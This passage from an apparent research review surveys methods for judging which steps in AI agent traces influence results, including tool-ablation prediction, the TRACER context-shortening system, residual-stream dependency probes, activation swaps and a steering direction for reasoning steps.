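A developer whose agent handles similar requests every day can spread the testing over many traces. Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task will succeed with a given set of tools. They used 512 runs per benchmark to test informative combinations of tools, including some with most tools missing. The predictions were right in 88.7% of cases, compared with 83.5% for Shapley values estimated from random samples, which took 6,144 runs.

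In one example, an assistant had to find a failed software release in a log and report it. The assistant used a command-line tool in 31% of unrestricted runs, so call counts suggested that it needed the tool. Without it, the assistant read a copy of the log from cloud storage and still succeeded. Removing the cloud-storage reader lowered the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05. The model can help a developer decide which tools to offer, but the command-line tool may still have supplied the evidence in the runs that used it.

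*TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the context of an agent that answers business questions at an online retailer. A small neural network takes the tool results in the context as input and predicts how shortening each one will affect later tool calls, total tokens and success. The system scores each result by comparing the predictions for shortening it with those for keeping it whole.

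The team checked these predictions by restoring the agent to a saved state and running it with one result shortened, then with that result intact, using three matched pairs of runs for each comparison. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. The network correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 84% of cases and found 82% of the three most consequential results.

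With only three pairs per comparison, measurement noise probably lowered the correlation. The 84% is harder to judge because it depends on how often each direction occurred. If keeping a result whole saved money in 80% of cases, a rule that always predicted a saving would score 80%.

The scores also compare a combined measure of repeated calls and tokens, which doesn't include whether the answer changed. When the system used summaries to shorten results, it learned to keep 65% of a database result but only 48% of a date lookup, which the agent can easily repeat. In the refund trace, the delivery date would be easy to look up again, but it still determined the refund. To find inert actions, a developer would have to train the network on changes in the answer. Even if the retrained network were as accurate, it would be better for choosing which steps to replay first than for deciding which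 to drop.

Both methods work without the agent's weights, but they need an environment where developers can run the agent many times. Their predictions may become unreliable when the tasks or tools change.

### Reading and changing the model's internal state

An analyst with access to a model's weights can look for signs of influence inside the model. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, trained a probe to predict which earlier tool calls supplied the arguments of later ones. Its input is the residual stream (the numbers that each layer of the model receives and updates) at the end of each of two calls, and its output is the probability that the later call depends on the earlier one.

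The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869 on 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 customer-service traces by Qwen3-32B. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen real edge above a randomly chosen pair without one, so guessing would give 0.5. A simpler predictor that used only the positions of the calls reached 0.792, and one that also used shared text and tool names reached 0.830. The internal state therefore added some information, but less than the 0.869 alone suggests.

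The training labels limit how useful the probe can be. Sun and Kazakov drew an edge when at least four consecutive characters of one call's output appeared in a later call's arguments. In the refund trace, that rule would match "C-17" and "0.90" but miss "120". It also misses transformed values and control dependences, as they acknowledge. An analyst who has the log can apply the same rule with very little computation, so a probe trained to reproduce it isn't yet a better detector.

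The probe also doesn't show what causes the agent's actions. When Sun and Kazakov replaced part of the model's state with its state from another trace, the probe's later predictions shifted slightly, but the agent's next tool call never changed. The model may represent a dependency in a form the probe can read but not use that representation to choose its actions.

Activation swaps test influence more directly. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* uses chains of two to six lookups among invented words, so the correct answer to every altered version is known. The researchers ran the model once normally and once with a fact changed, so that one reasoning step named a different word. They then copied the internal state at that step from the second run into the first, left the visible text unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model uses the internal state at that step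 to reach its answer, it should give the answer that the changed word implies.

This happened for 76.9% of steps with Qwen3-4B, but for 11.3% when the researchers put the copied state at a random position. Copying the state of the original fact in the prompt succeeded in 83% of cases, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as the original facts. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68.4% on chains of two lookups to 29.7% on chains of six.

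The known target makes the swap more informative than an ordinary deletion, since random damage to the model's state is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer. An analyst could set a similar target for the refund trace, where an exchange rate of 0.80 should lead to 96 euros. But the swap still requires replay, because every tested step needs a second run and a new continuation. The experiment limited this computation by using short chains and always choosing the most probable token, so one continuation per step was enough.

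Zhao and colleagues looked for a general internal sign that a model is using a step. They took steps with very high and very low True-Thinking Scores and averaged the model's internal state at the end of each kind. The difference between the two averages is the TrueThinking direction:

$$v = \mu_{\text{high}} - \mu_{\text{low}}.$$

Adding $v$ to the model's state while it processes a step should make the model rely on that step more, and subtracting $v$ should do the opposite. The first test used cases in which a model answered correctly despite an error in the step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, adding $v$ made the answer wrong in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a random change of the same size. The second test used cases in which the error had misled the model. Subtracting $v$ restored the right answer in 55.7% of them, compared with 26.9% for a random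 change.

The results varied between models. On the same problems, a Llama model followed the error in 17.6% of cases, compared with 24.8% when the team increased the model's attention to the step. On another set of problems, subtracting the direction corrected 91.2% of a Nemotron model's answers, but random changes corrected 76.5%. These figures come from the best-performing layer for each method, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

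The direction can make a model use a step it would otherwise ignore. Adding it fixed up to about 51% of cases where a model had written a correct check but still gave a wrong answer, which is evidence that some unused checks contain useful information. The direction is unproven as a detector. An analyst could measure how far each step's internal state points along it in a single pass over the trace, but successful steering doesn't show that this score would separate inert steps from influential ones. Finding the direction also requires first computing True-Thinking Scores for many steps, and each score takes four forced answers.

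The table summarises what an analyst needs for each estimate once any training is complete.

| Estimate | Work on a new trace | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on random deletions | about 32 scoring passes | probabilities of a given text |
| Learned prediction of which tools a task needs | no replays | none |
| Learned prediction of a result's later cost | no replays | none |
| Dependency probe | one pass | weights |
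| Activation swap | an altered run and a continuation per step | weights |
| Score along the TrueThinking direction (untested) | one pass | weights |

The companies that make closed models such as Claude and GPT could apply the last three to their own agents, but outside auditors usually can't. An auditor could instead run the recorded text through an open model, but this would only show which steps the open model represents or uses. The open model may handle the trace differently from the agent that wrote it.
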